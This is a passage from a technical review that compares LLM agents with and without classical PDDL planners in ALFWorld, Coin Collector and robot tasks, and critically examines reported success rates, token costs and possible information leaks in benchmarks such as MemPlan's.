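| GPT-4o, commands only | 127.18 | 41 | 6.79 million |
| GPT-4o with rules | 34.69 | 16 | 13.09 million |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 38.18 | 15 | 5.07 million |
| ReAct, GPT-5.1 | 10.92 | 8.8 | 2.74 million |
| PDDLego+, standard replies | 15.47 | – | 1.82 million |
| PDDLego+, detailed errors | 14.32 | – | 2.31 million |
| MemPlan | 6.91 | 6.9 | 0.906 million |

With GPT-5.1, MemPlan uses four fewer commands per task than ReAct on average, but about half of that difference comes from the two tasks that ReAct failed. In successful runs, the difference is probably about two commands. The table doesn't support a similar estimate for PDDLego+ because its failed runs may have ended early, after too many unsuccessful repairs.

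The difference in tokens is clearer. MemPlan used a third as many as ReAct with GPT-5.1, and a 7B model processed them, which takes far less computation per token than a frontier model. This comparison leaves out the roughly 500 GPU hours that Song and Hoehndorf spent on training, so the overall saving in computation depends on how often someone uses the agent. GPT-4o used about 2,800 tokens per command with the rules in English and 400 without them, because it had to reread the rules before every command.

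MemPlan's comparison with LLM-DP is less informative. In Song and Hoehndorf's main ALFWorld comparison, LLM-DP's success rate for each type of task, average number of commands and token total all match those in the 2023 paper. The ReAct baseline that scored 54% also matches on these measures, although Song and Hoehndorf list its model as GPT-4o. They almost certainly reused the old GPT-3.5 results, so MemPlan's advantage over LLM-DP reflects three years of progress in language models as well as a different method.

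Dagan and colleagues describe the 2023 step counts as averages over successful runs, but some of them can't be. ReAct solved five of the 17 tasks that involve two objects, with a reported average of 24.94 commands. The average of five whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.2, whereas 424 commands over all 17 tasks averages to 24.94 when rounded. The 2023 averages therefore seem to include failures, but under a different limit from MemPlan's.

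### MemPlan's very short searches

MemPlan's average of 6.91 commands is surprisingly low for an agent that has to search. Benke's six expert solutions, which go straight to the object, average 5.9 commands when weighted by the number of test tasks of each type. MemPlan apparently needed only about one command more than a player who already knew where everything was.

The counting method doesn't explain this. MemPlan's assumption about where an object is isn't a command, but according to the appendix, every command the agent sends counts as a step, including going to an empty cabinet, opening it, and typing "look" when no listed command matches the plan. Each wrong guess should therefore add at least one step.

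Good guesses about where to look could keep the searches short. MemPlan ranks places by how similar their descriptions are to the goal, which can favour a cabinet over a bathtub when the agent needs a mug but helps little in choosing between cabinet 3 and cabinet 7. Even with a language model's guesses, LLM-DP averaged 13 commands.

Six solutions are only a rough guide to 134 tasks, and MemPlan's may have been unusually short. But its TextWorld example file lists rooms and objects that the agent shouldn't have seen yet. If the agent also received hidden facts in ALFWorld, that would explain both its short searches and its perfect score. An independent rerun that records what the agent knew at each step could show whether it did.

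The other conditions were more even. Song and Hoehndorf gave the compared agents the same list of valid commands wherever the environment supplies one, but only MemPlan had a fine-tuned model.

### Why PDDLego+ improved from 38% to 95%

PDDLego+ solved at most 38% of the ALFWorld tasks with o3-mini in Gong and colleagues' original test, but 92.5% to 94.8% in Song and Hoehndorf's rerun. The most likely reason for the increase is the language model. Song and Hoehndorf don't name the model for PDDLego+ in their list of settings, but it was probably newer than o3-mini. Agents that used only a language model improved even more between the two studies, from 5% with o3-mini to 98.5% with GPT-5.1.

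The rerun doesn't appear to have supplied a domain file, so the model still had to write the rules. However, the model did receive the list of valid commands, which reveals part of the rules because an action missing from the list probably has an unmet precondition.

The tasks also differed. Gong and colleagues chose their games by hand, and a fifth of them involved slicing or other difficult actions. The six standard task types don't include slicing, and leaving out that fifth of the games raises the original score from 38% to 46%.

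Detailed error messages mattered less than Gong and colleagues expected. In the rerun, PDDLego+ solved 127 tasks with detailed messages and 124 with the game's standard replies. The list of valid commands may have provided some of the same information.

The rerun also reversed the original comparison with language-model-only agents. PDDLego+ solved five to eight fewer tasks than ReAct with GPT-5.1. The five-task gap could be due to chance, but the eight-task gap probably isn't. If PDDLego+ also used GPT-5.1, the planner made the agent slightly less reliable when the model had to write the rules itself.

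### One model without a planner, from 15% to 97%

Other results from 2026 show how much a score depends on the set-up. Five tests of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, all without a classical planner, gave these success rates:

- 14.9% of 134 tasks with ReAct and a limit of 30 commands, in the tests by Lu and colleagues;
- 33.0% of 109 tasks with ReAct and the model's long reasoning switched off, in *ACCORD* (2026);
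- 53.0% of 134 tasks with standard prompts and two attempts at each task, in the Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026);
- 90% of 60 runs with a limit of 50 commands, in Benke's thesis;
- 97.0% of 134 tasks with two attempts, after *HarnessX* had tuned the agent's program.

The range is nearly twice as wide as the gap between ReAct and LLM-DP in 2023. One cause is the format of the commands. In Benke's early experiments, smaller models often added extra text or sent several commands at once, so he required each action to be a structured tool call with a named action and its arguments. His program also warned the model not to repeat a command after the reply "Nothing happens". *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* gives no ALFWorld scores for ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1 because both got stuck sending malformed commands. With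 Qwen3-235B, ReAct solved 61% of tasks and the study's own method solved 97%.

The highest scores also come from easier tests. Benke repeated the same six tasks ten times each, so the 90% score may not hold for the other 128 tasks. In *HarnessX*, Claude Opus 4.6 analyzed the failures and rewrote the prompts, tools and control code over several rounds. The reported score comes from the best round, measured on the same tasks used to make these changes, and a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. Under these conditions, GPT-5.4's score rose from 76.9% to 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 83.6% to 94.8%.

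Small models can also learn to succeed without a planner. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) used reinforcement learning in ALFWorld to train Qwen2.5-7B to choose its own commands. The trained model reached a 96.1% success rate, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 90.1%. MemPlan builds on the same 7B model but did not train it in ALFWorld, relying instead on the supplied domain file. For a model of this size, a planner with correct rules can apparently replace training in the game, but training achieves nearly the same success rate where it is possible.

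## Should an agent plan on what it has seen or on what it guesses?

An agent that sees only part of its world has to decide how far to plan before it looks again. Huang and colleagues call an agent conservative if it plans only over facts it has observed, and aggressive if it assumes the missing facts and plans all the way to the goal. This choice is separate from the choice of whether to use a classical planner, so there are four combinations. In the three-room house, where the coin is in the pantry behind the closed door, their first plans might be:

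| | Language-model-only agent | Planner-backed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | The model writes "move east" and waits for the next description. | The problem file lists only the kitchen's exits, the goal is to enter an unvisited room, and the planner returns "move east". |
| Aggressive | The model supposes that the coin is in the corridor and writes "move east, take coin". | The model adds `(item-in coin corridor)` to the problem file, the goal is to hold the coin, and the planner returns "move east, take coin". |

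Both aggressive agents get an error when they try to take a coin that isn't there. They then assume the coin is behind the door and write a second plan, which works. The conservative agents need three plans (enter the corridor, enter the pantry, take the coin), but the game rejects none of their commands. If the aggressive agents had guessed the pantry first, they would have finished with one plan of three commands.

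ReAct and PDDLego+ are conservative (they plan on what the agent has seen), and Plan-and-Act is aggressive (it also plans on guesses). Huang and colleagues built the fourth combination themselves, an aggressive agent with a formal planner, by having the model write its assumptions into the problem file. LLM-DP is similar, but it samples several imagined worlds instead of assuming one.

### A hundred maps and a hundred households

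Huang and colleagues tested all four combinations in two environments of their own. The first is a version of Coin Collector with 100 maps, each with nine numbered rooms. The agent knows which room holds the coin but must move around to discover the 8 to 11 connections between rooms. The shortest route to the coin takes two to six moves.

Room numbers don't indicate the layout, so the aggressive agents played each map both with and without ten statistics that substitute for common sense. For example, room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the maps. Five statistics describe common connections (81% to 86%) and five describe rare ones (8% to 19%). The conservative agents never received them, because the study counts even choosing an exit based on a belief as commitment.

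The second environment has 100 household tasks in the style of ALFWorld, such as putting a pair of slippers in the hall cabinet. Each home has five rooms, and each room has three objects and three places to put things. The agent knows all the names but not where anything is or how the rooms connect. The contents are realistic, so a model can guess from ordinary knowledge.

The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, though Gemini played only ten household tasks because of cost. In the agents with a planner, the model wrote both PDDL files, could revise faulty ones up to three times, and passed them to the classical planner metric-FF.

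An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or the simulator rejects a command. After a rejection, the agent plans again from where it stands. In Coin Collector, the limit was one more attempt than the number of hidden connections. In the households, it was 20 attempts: one for each of the 15 places to inspect, one for each of the four connections, and a final one. A conservative agent can make many plans within one attempt.

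### Fewer calls, more rejected commands

These are the Coin Collector results, averaged over the three models:

| Agent | Maps solved | Failed attempts per map | Model calls per map | Output tokens per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only, conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 | 53 |
| Language model only, aggressive | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 | 103 |
| Language model only, aggressive with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 | 87 |
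| Planner-backed, conservative | 92% | 0.73 | 5.14 | 1,665 |
| Planner-backed, aggressive | 91% | 2.96 | 4.19 | 1,470 |
| Planner-backed, aggressive with statistics | 90% | 2.08 | 3.27 | 1,245 |

The token counts leave out hidden reasoning, so they understate the cost.

Without statistics, guessing reduced calls by 13% for the language-model-only agent and 18% for the planner-backed one, but it caused many more failures. With statistics, the reductions rose to 42% and 36%. Most of the larger reduction seems to come from the statistics rather than from acting on guesses. For the language-model-only agent, guessing alone saved about 0.6 calls per map, and adding the statistics saved another 1.3. A conservative agent that used the statistics only to choose which exit to explore might keep part of that saving without the extra failures, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test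 one.

Longer routes require more guesses. If a plan relies on two unseen connections that each exist in 84% of maps, and the two are independent, both exist 71% of the time. With four such connections, all four exist 50% of the time. In the experiment, the language-model-only agent with statistics averaged 0.83 failed attempts on maps with a two-move route and 3.05 on maps with a four-move route. The conservative version averaged near zero failed attempts on both, but its calls rose from 3.1 to 5.8.

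Whether guessing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. Guessing with statistics saved the language-model-only agent 1.84 calls per map but added 1.49 failed attempts, so it is worthwhile if a failure is less bad than about 1.2 extra model calls. Without statistics, the threshold is about 0.2 calls. Both thresholds exclude the call needed to replan after a failure, which the totals already include. In a text game, a rejected command may have no other consequence.

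Huang and colleagues describe fewer failed attempts as greater safety, but the number of failures is only a rough measure of safety. Their simulators leave the world unchanged when they reject a command, so no failure did any damage. An accepted command can do more harm, for example by taking the agent through a gate that locks behind it. Wrong guesses also went unnoticed at first, because each move in a plan names a direction and a destination, but the simulators follow only the direction. In 20% of the aggressive planning rounds, the agent walked into a different room from the one in its plan, and nearly all of these rounds later ended with a rejected command.

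Simple search programs also solved every map. One always walked to the nearest room it had seen but not visited, and it needed 7.2 actions on average without knowing which room held the coin. Another knew the coin's room but guessed the missing connections by a fixed rule, and it needed 13.6. The shortest solutions average 4.1. Success rates near 100% are therefore unremarkable in this environment, and uninformed guessing can take more actions than methodical exploration.

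### The planner-backed agents' errors

In the households, the planner-backed agents did far worse than the language-model-only agents:

| Agent | DeepSeek: solved | Failed attempts | Calls | Qwen: solved | Failed attempts | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only, conservative | 100% | 1.33 | 5.69 | 100% | 0.14 | 5.89 |
| Language model only, aggressive | 98% | 2.83 | 3.81 | 100% | 2.67 | 3.67 |
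| Planner-backed, conservative | 63% | 11.58 | 24.41 | 30% | 5.29 | 18.26 |
| Planner-backed, aggressive | 75% | 10.65 | 12.34 | 26% | 3.07 | 6.20 |

The planner-backed agents also wrote roughly 50 to 100 times as many tokens. Gemini solved nine or ten of its ten tasks with the planner, but it failed about six attempts per task, compared with 1.5 to 4 without the planner.

Qwen's lower failure counts are misleading. It lost about 70% of its planner-backed tasks, and if those runs had used all 20 attempts, its average would have been at least 14, not the actual 3.3 and 5.6. Most of the lost runs must have ended early, probably because Qwen couldn't produce usable PDDL within three revisions. The same kind of error caused most of its losses in Coin Collector.

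Without a planner, conservative agents failed less often in the household environments, as they had in Coin Collector. With a planner, DeepSeek and Qwen failed more often when they were conservative, probably because a conservative agent rewrites its files after every successful stage, which gives the model more chances to make PDDL errors.

In Coin Collector, DeepSeek failed 1.59 attempts per map as a conservative planner-backed agent, and 1.52 of those failures happened because the problem file put the agent in the wrong room. The model had typically copied the starting room into the new file. In the three-room house, for example, the file would still contain `(at kitchen)` after the agent had walked to the corridor. The planner might then return "open door to south", which the game would reject because the corridor has no such door.

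The same mistake made DeepSeek fail about 30 of 100 maps even when the description listed every connection, because each agent then had only one attempt. The aggressive version, which planned the whole route at once, failed none for this reason. An ordinary program could update the agent's location after each accepted move, so this weakness isn't inherent in using a planner.

### Probabilities in a problem file

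Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treated the statistics nearly as facts. When the aggressive planner-backed agents had the statistics, more of the unseen connections in their problem files came from those statistics. The models also relied much more on high percentages than on low ones.

This is partly a result of the design. A classical problem file can't record a probability such as 86%. The prompt also told the model to infer whatever was missing, so writing down the most likely connections was a sensible response. The statistics reduced failures from wrong assumptions by 42% to 46%.

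Gemini's errors are stronger evidence of over-reliance. When it received the statistics, it made more failed attempts that contradicted an already known connection, up from 0.47 to 0.79 per map. In some cases it put a likely connection back in the file after seeing that the connection was absent.

The statistics were also perfectly accurate, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the same 100 maps they used for testing. The 40% saving is therefore closer to a best case than to what an agent could expect from statistics about other buildings. Huang and colleagues expect misleading statistics to cause serious errors, but did not test this.

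### Switching between the two

The study also tested two hybrids. In the "free" version, the model decides whether to guess. In the "fixed" version, it starts by guessing and becomes conservative after a set number of failures.

With statistics, the fixed language-model-only agent averaged 1.05 failed attempts and 2.87 calls, between the two pure strategies. At those rates, it does best of the three if one failure is as bad as about 0.7 to 1.5 extra model calls. The free version averaged 1.39 failures and 2.48 calls, almost the same as the aggressive agent, so the models apparently guessed most of the time.

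Switching between strategies worked less well with a planner. Without statistics, the fixed hybrid needed 5.62 calls per map, more than either pure strategy, and failed nearly as often as the aggressive agent. DeepSeek again lost track of which room it was in.

A rule based on what the agent knows might work better than one based on counting failures. In *Sequential Planning in Large Partially Observable Environments guided by LLMs*, Paul (2023) built an agent that plans over a graph of states it has already visited. The agent asks GPT-4 Turbo to guess a sequence of commands only where the graph ends. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes when to replan as an open question and says a fixed interval is unlikely to suit every situation.

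A long plan doesn't always require guesses. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared agents that answer questions by calling search and database tools. Agents that wrote a whole plan and revised it only after a failure were as accurate as agents that chose one call at a time, and used a third to a half of the tokens. For example, a plan for finding out whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company can look up the parent's name in one step and pass it to the next, without guessing it. This works because the steps are the same whatever the name is. In the three-room house, however, the next command depends on what the agent finds in the corridor.

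### Planning for every possibility

Planning researchers have another option, which is to plan for every state that could be true. They call the set of such states a belief state. If the coin is either in the corridor or in the pantry, the belief state in the kitchen contains two worlds. After action *a* and observation *o*, Brafman and Shani update a belief state *b* to

*b*′ = {*a*(*s*) : *s* is in *b*, and *a* would produce *o* in *s*}.

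When the agent moves east and sees no coin, only the pantry world remains.

A conformant plan is a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, without relying on observations. No such plan exists for the house under its original rules, because "take coin" is impossible in a room without the coin. Suppose the agent had a "grab" action that picks up the coin if it is there and otherwise does nothing. Then "move east, grab, move west, open door to south, move south, grab" would work in both worlds.

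*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) translates such problems into a form that an ordinary classical planner can solve. The simplest version of the translation replaces each fact with two: that the agent knows it is true, and that the agent knows it is false. If neither is in the file, the fact is unknown. This gets around the closed-world assumption, but the planner still misses plans like the one with "grab", which depend on considering each possible location in turn. With the full translation, the planner can find these plans, but the translation grows exponentially in the worst case.

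A contingent plan uses observations to choose between branches:

```
move east
if the coin is in the corridor:
    take coin
otherwise:
    move west
    open door to south
    move south
    take coin
```

The environment never rejects a command from this plan, but the plan can need 1,024 branches to cover ten independent yes-or-no observations. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts also allow 1,024 possible worlds and about 10³⁰⁸ belief states, too many for a planner to examine.

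Some planners also attach a probability to each possible state. If *T* gives the probability of each next state and *Z* the probability of each observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

*b*′(*s*′) = *Z*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*),

where the sum is over all earlier states *s*, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the coin is in the corridor with probability 1/3, and that an agent there overlooks it 10% of the time. If the agent sees no coin, the probability falls to (1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3), or about 5%. The agent would try the pantry next but, unlike MemPlan, could return to the corridor later.

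Before these methods can build the branches, they need a complete model of which worlds are possible, what every action does in each, and what the agent would observe there. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) calls the last part a sensor model. An agent that has just read its first description of a house doesn't know how many rooms there are, let alone how often it will fail to notice a coin.

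Adding a language model doesn't remove this requirement. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate program calculates the probabilities and shows the language model only the result, not the history. This agent did better than ReAct on two test problems, but the program received the correct model of each problem in advance.

Planners have often done well by guessing and replanning instead. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a program that won the 2004 competition for planning with uncertain action outcomes. It planned as if each action would have its most likely outcome, and replanned when something else happened. It failed on most trials in problems where a bad outcome could make the goal unreachable. Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies*, give the everyday example of someone who trusts a sunny forecast, leaves their umbrella at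 home, and can't use it when the rain starts.

A language model could supply the list of possible worlds, but Huang and colleagues found few systems that combine planning under uncertainty with models written by a language model. They consider Tru-POMDP the closest to their own aggressive approach. It generates explicit hypotheses about hidden objects and goals before it searches.

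## Do the findings carry over to robots and simulated households?

A text game correctly reports the result of each action. If the agent opens a drawer, the game lists what is inside. A robot has to work out from camera images where things are, whether its arm can reach them and whether its last movement succeeded. Some of its mistakes, such as breaking a plate, can't be undone. Few studies test planner-backed agents under all of these conditions. Many studies use simulators in which every valid action succeeds, and some only check the finished plan with a validator.

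### A correct plan for a bowl

Suppose that a robot must move a bowl from a closed cabinet to the sink. The domain and problem files are correct, and so is the planner's four-step plan. Every step can still fail:

| Action | What the planner checks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| open the cabinet | robot at cabinet, gripper empty | The robot stands too close, and its base blocks the door. |
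| pick up the bowl | cabinet open, bowl inside, gripper empty | The camera mistakes a plate for the bowl. |
| carry the bowl to the sink | robot holding the bowl | The bowl slips out of the gripper. |
| put the bowl in the sink | robot at sink, holding the bowl | The robot lets go too early, and the bowl breaks. |

If the robot detects either of the first two failures, it can correct its problem file and plan again. A dropped bowl may also survive, but if it breaks, a new plan cannot repair it.

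*VerifLM* (2026) proposes a final position for an object and checks it against physical constraints. In real-robot tests with exact 3D models of the objects, it found a suitable position in 160 of 216 trials, and the robot achieved that position in 155 of them. When the system had to estimate the objects' shapes, the numbers fell to 146 and 130. It sometimes overestimated the size of one cup and underestimated the size of another, so it could find no way to stack them. A PDDL action for stacking cups would need a fact about whether they fit, and that fact would come from the same estimates.

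### Skills instead of rules

SayCan, the system in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), uses a language model to choose among skills that a real robot has already learned. The language model estimates how useful each skill is for the instruction, and a learned value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two estimates.

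Suppose the robot is across the room from the bowl. The language model gives "pick up the bowl" 0.6 and "go to the cabinet" 0.3, but the value function puts their chances of success at 5% and 90%. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the cabinet. The value function partly serves as a precondition, but it covers only the next skill. *Inner Monologue* (2022) adds feedback in words, such as whether the last skill succeeded, so the model can try again.

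Individual skills still fail often. *Verify2Act* (2026) tests a small real robot arm that rearranges four coloured blocks. All the compared agents use GPT-4o with the same prompts and skills, but Verify2Act also predicts the result of a proposed plan before the arm moves. The agent that simply carried out GPT-4o's first plan completed 53.3% of the tasks. The predictions raised the share of successful steps from 69.2% to 82.5%. If steps succeed or fail independently, this improvement would raise the chance of completing a three-step task from 33% to 56%.

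### DELTA: planning from a map of the house

Liu, Palmieri and colleagues (2024), in *DELTA*, start from a scene graph, a map that lists a building's rooms, the connections between them, and the items in each room. Their system works in five steps:

1. The language model writes a domain file from a description of the actions.
2. It removes items from the scene graph that don't matter for the task.
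3. It turns the remaining graph and the instruction into a problem file.
4. It splits the goal into an ordered list of subgoals.
5. Fast Downward solves the subgoals one after another, starting each from the state in which the last one ended.

The order of the subgoals can matter. In the cleaning task, the robot has to mop two rooms, and mopping makes the mop dirty, so the subgoals must include cleaning the mop between rooms.

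The tests covered four tasks in three buildings, with 50 trials for each combination. The agent without a planner received the same kinds of information: the rules, the environment and the goal. SayPlan, another agent without a classical planner, searches the scene graph and revises its plan up to four times after feedback from a simulator. LLM+P, as in its original tests, received a finished domain file. These are the success rates with GPT-4o:

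| Agent | Collect PC parts | Set the table | Clean the house | Set up an office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 70% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| SayPlan without revisions | 9% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| SayPlan | 69% | 71% | 54% | 40% |
| LLM+P | 76% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DELTA without subgoals | 97% | 99% | 80% | 69% |
| DELTA | 98% | 100% | 80% | 75% |

The first two tasks consist of separate errands, while the last two require actions in a certain order. GPT-4o alone never completed the ordered tasks, but SayPlan often did, so SayPlan's feedback partly made up for the lack of a planner.

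LLM+P failed mainly because its planner ran out of time. The planner had 60 seconds and was set to find the shortest plan, which is much harder than finding any valid plan. Many of these trials might have succeeded with a less demanding setting. DELTA avoided most timeouts by removing irrelevant items. It then split the goal, which cut the planning time for collecting PC parts in one building from 52 seconds to 0.013 seconds but raised the success rate by at most six percentage points. Splitting the goal also made the cleaning plans one to four actions longer than necessary.

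The remaining errors were mostly in the PDDL. In 37 of 600 trials, the model wrote false facts, such as a connection between two rooms that aren't adjacent, and in 25 it left out attributes of items. With Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker translator, DELTA completed no cleaning tasks. A validator checked all the plans, and none were run on a robot or in a physical simulator. The system also assumed a complete map.

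*LLM+MAP* (2025) applies the same combination of language model and PDDL to a robot with two arms. It treats the arms as two agents in one planning problem and produces a partial-order plan, which fixes the order of two actions only when one depends on the other. One arm could open the cabinet while the other cleared a space in the sink, but neither could take out the bowl until the door was open.

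### LLM-REGRESS: reasoning backwards from the goal

DELTA would fail if the map left out the bowl. LLM-REGRESS, from Liu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Planning via Lifted Regression with LLM-Inferred Affordances for Embodied Agents*, can plan before it has seen the objects it needs, because it starts from the goal. For an action *a* that adds something the goal *g* requires and deletes nothing it requires, the earlier subgoal is

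*g*′ = (*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*).

The formula removes what the action achieves from the goal and adds what the action needs. In the three-room house, the goal is to hold the coin, and only "take" achieves it. The subgoal before that is `(at ?r)` and `(item-in coin ?r)`, which means being in some room that contains the coin. A forward search finds no plan while the coin is hidden, but this backward search produces a plan that leaves the room unspecified.

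In a kitchen, the plan may also leave a tool unspecified. To get a clean plate, the agent works backwards to the subgoal of holding a plate near some object that can clean it. It explores at random, records what it sees, and asks GPT-4o which of those objects could clean a plate. GPT-4o might choose the sink. An object's affordances are the actions it makes possible. ALFWorld has about 93,750 possible affordances, but LLM-REGRESS asks only about those its current plan needs.

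The study used ALFWorld, a harder version with more varied affordances, and 30 simulated tabletop tasks about which objects can rest on others. All agents used GPT-4o:

| Agent | ALFWorld | Harder ALFWorld | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 21% | 12% | 27% |
| ReAct with the action rules in English | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| ReAct with worked examples | 70% | 57% | 72% |
| Forward planner with all objects and locations | 35% | 29% | 38% |
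| LLM-REGRESS | 95% | 84% | 83% |

The fairest comparison is with ReAct given the same action rules in English, but that baseline looks weak. In Song and Hoehndorf's test, GPT-4o solved 86% of ALFWorld's tasks when given written rules and a list of valid commands. The forward planner had more information than LLM-REGRESS about where things were, but it did badly because GPT-4o had to write out every affordance in advance. This took about 4,000 tokens per task and left many chances for error.

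Wrong affordances also account for most of LLM-REGRESS's own failures. With correct affordances, it solved every ordinary ALFWorld task, every tabletop task, and 98% of the harder ALFWorld tasks. When it assumed that every action works on every object, it solved 12% of the ordinary ALFWorld tasks. Some of GPT-4o's answers followed common sense but not the simulator's rules. *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* extends this backward search to predicates in ordinary language and to images.

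### Tru-POMDP: weighing several possible kitchens

A person might ask a robot to "prepare the kitchen for a party" without saying what to fetch. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to guess which objects the person wants, where each should go, and where the hidden ones are now. Each combination of guesses is one possible world, weighted in proportion to the product of the model's confidence scores. If the model gives 0.7 to the guess that the person wants cereal and 0.6 to the guess that the cereal is in the pantry cabinet, the product is 0.42.

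When the robot opens the cabinet, the program deletes every world that contradicts what the robot sees. If the remaining worlds have a total weight below 0.3, the language model proposes new ones to bring the total back to 1. For example, if the remaining worlds total 0.2, the new ones share 0.8.

A search program then compares actions across these worlds, considering what the robot would see after each one and how far it would have to travel. The robot carries out only the first action before the program searches again. Unlike LLM-DP's shortest-plan rule, this method accounts for the consequences of a wrong guess.

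The tests used 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens with up to 29 closed storage places, and every agent used GPT-4.1. On tasks with at least three objects, ReAct succeeded less than 20% of the time. Adding a description of the object types, actions and goals raised its success rate to about 40%, and Tru-POMDP did even better.

Two changes to Tru-POMDP are more informative because they keep the same language model. When the program kept only the most likely world, performance dropped substantially. When GPT-4.1 received the weighted worlds and chose the next action itself, the success rate was the lowest of any version tested. The model had the same guesses in both cases, so this is direct evidence that search helps, which the ALFWorld comparisons don't provide. But the planner is not classical, and the simulator had perfect perception and no failed actions.

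*PO-PDDL* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses those two remaining problems by extending PDDL so that an action can have several outcomes and an observation can be wrong, each with a probability. The system learns these probabilities from videos of a real robot by reconstructing the likely state at each moment and looking for places where the images don't match it. If a robot tried to pick up a cup 50 times and dropped it five times, for example, the file might give that action a 90% chance of success. On long real-robot tasks, this method did better than other ways of learning PDDL or probabilistic models. Those comparisons are between learned models, so they don't show how a language model would do without a planner.

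### From camera images to PDDL

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can read a problem file's starting facts from a photograph, but it can misread them. In an example from Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, a robot has to put a book on a shelf. A radio behind the robot's gripper causes the model to record that the robot is already holding the book, so the planner sends the robot to the shelf empty-handed.

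Their system, RoVLaP, asks the model about each fact separately and uses the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false". If the most likely answer is that the image doesn't show enough, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. For each new image, the system multiplies the fact's current odds by the odds from that image. A fact with probability 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so a second image that also gives 0.8 raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%.

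RoVLaP then collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and searches for a single plan that works in all of them (a conformant plan). If a bowl may be on the counter or in a closed cabinet, the plan opens the cabinet first, since this does no harm if the bowl is on the counter.

The comparison ran in iGibson, a simulator in which actions can fail because of collisions or the limits of the robot's arm. All three agents used GPT-4.1 and received the same images and information from the PDDL files:

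| Agent | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 chooses the actions | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 reads the facts, a classical planner finds the actions | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0% |
| RoVLaP | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials. If those were the numbers, GPT-4.1 alone succeeded in 7 of 38 trials, a classical planner that used a single reading of the image succeeded in 9, and an agent that planned for several readings succeeded in 27. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, but planning for several readings helped a lot.

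Azran and colleagues prove that RoVLaP eventually finds a plan that works from the true state, provided the state stays the same and the model is always more likely to be right than wrong about visible facts. The misleading radio violates the second condition. Several photographs from the same angle could repeat the mistake, and multiplying their odds would make the robot more confident in it. RoVLaP also doesn't plan actions to get a better view. *Seeing is Believing* (2025), which includes tests on a physical Spot robot, does take into account the information an action provides, but its planning model assumes that each observation is correct.

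Vision-language models can also write the rules. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) gives one an expert demonstration, a task description and the names of the available actions. The model writes both PDDL files, uses tools to measure distances and timing that a single image doesn't show, and corrects its files after errors. This system averaged 93.3% success, compared with 78.3% for a planner that relied on a vision-language model. The gap measures the benefit of PDDL only to the extent that both systems had the demonstration and the same chances to correct errors.

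A robot can also use a problem file to follow what a person is doing. In *Visual Task Modeling and Automated Planning for Humanoid Robots in Education* (2026), a vision-language model compares photographs of a sorting exercise before and after a student's move. It then updates the file and removes the completed actions from the plan. The robot can offer help or point out a mistake.

### Which step fails

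*Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) tests a model's abilities separately in two household simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome, because a robot's final success rate doesn't show whether a failure came from misunderstanding the request or choosing the wrong actions. The model has to turn an instruction into a formal goal, divide a task into subgoals, order actions, and predict each action's preconditions and effects in a notation like PDDL.

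*Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) reports results for two small models in VirtualHome, before and after adding a method that combines several answers:

| Step and measure | OpenPangu-7B | With the method | Qwen2.5-7B | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the goal (precision) | 30% | 54% | 49% | 18% |
| Choosing subgoals (success) | 41% | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| Ordering actions (success) | 14% | 33% | 32% | 36% |
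| Predicting preconditions and effects (precision) | 12% | 56% | 26% | 58% |

The measures differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But both models scored low on predicting preconditions and effects until they got help, which fits the difficulty models have with domain files. Qwen's drop from 49% to 18% also shows that a method can improve one step and make another worse.

The weakest step depends on the simulator. *ReCAPA* (2026), a method for correcting errors before they spread, succeeded on 77% of BEHAVIOR's action-ordering tasks but only 53% of its subgoal tasks. In VirtualHome, it succeeded on 94.5% of the subgoal tasks, but the rules it predicted had an F1 score of only 64.9%. The planning success rate with those rules was still 84.6%, so some errors in the rules evidently didn't affect the plans, as in PDDLego+'s successful runs.

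A mistake in reading the goal affects every later step. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) trains a model first to follow the benchmark's format and then to choose among its own candidate goals. The trained model did better than ordinary prompting and step-by-step reasoning. It needed the first stage, which suggests that some low scores reflect unfamiliar notation rather than a misunderstanding of the request.

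### Newer models as robot planners

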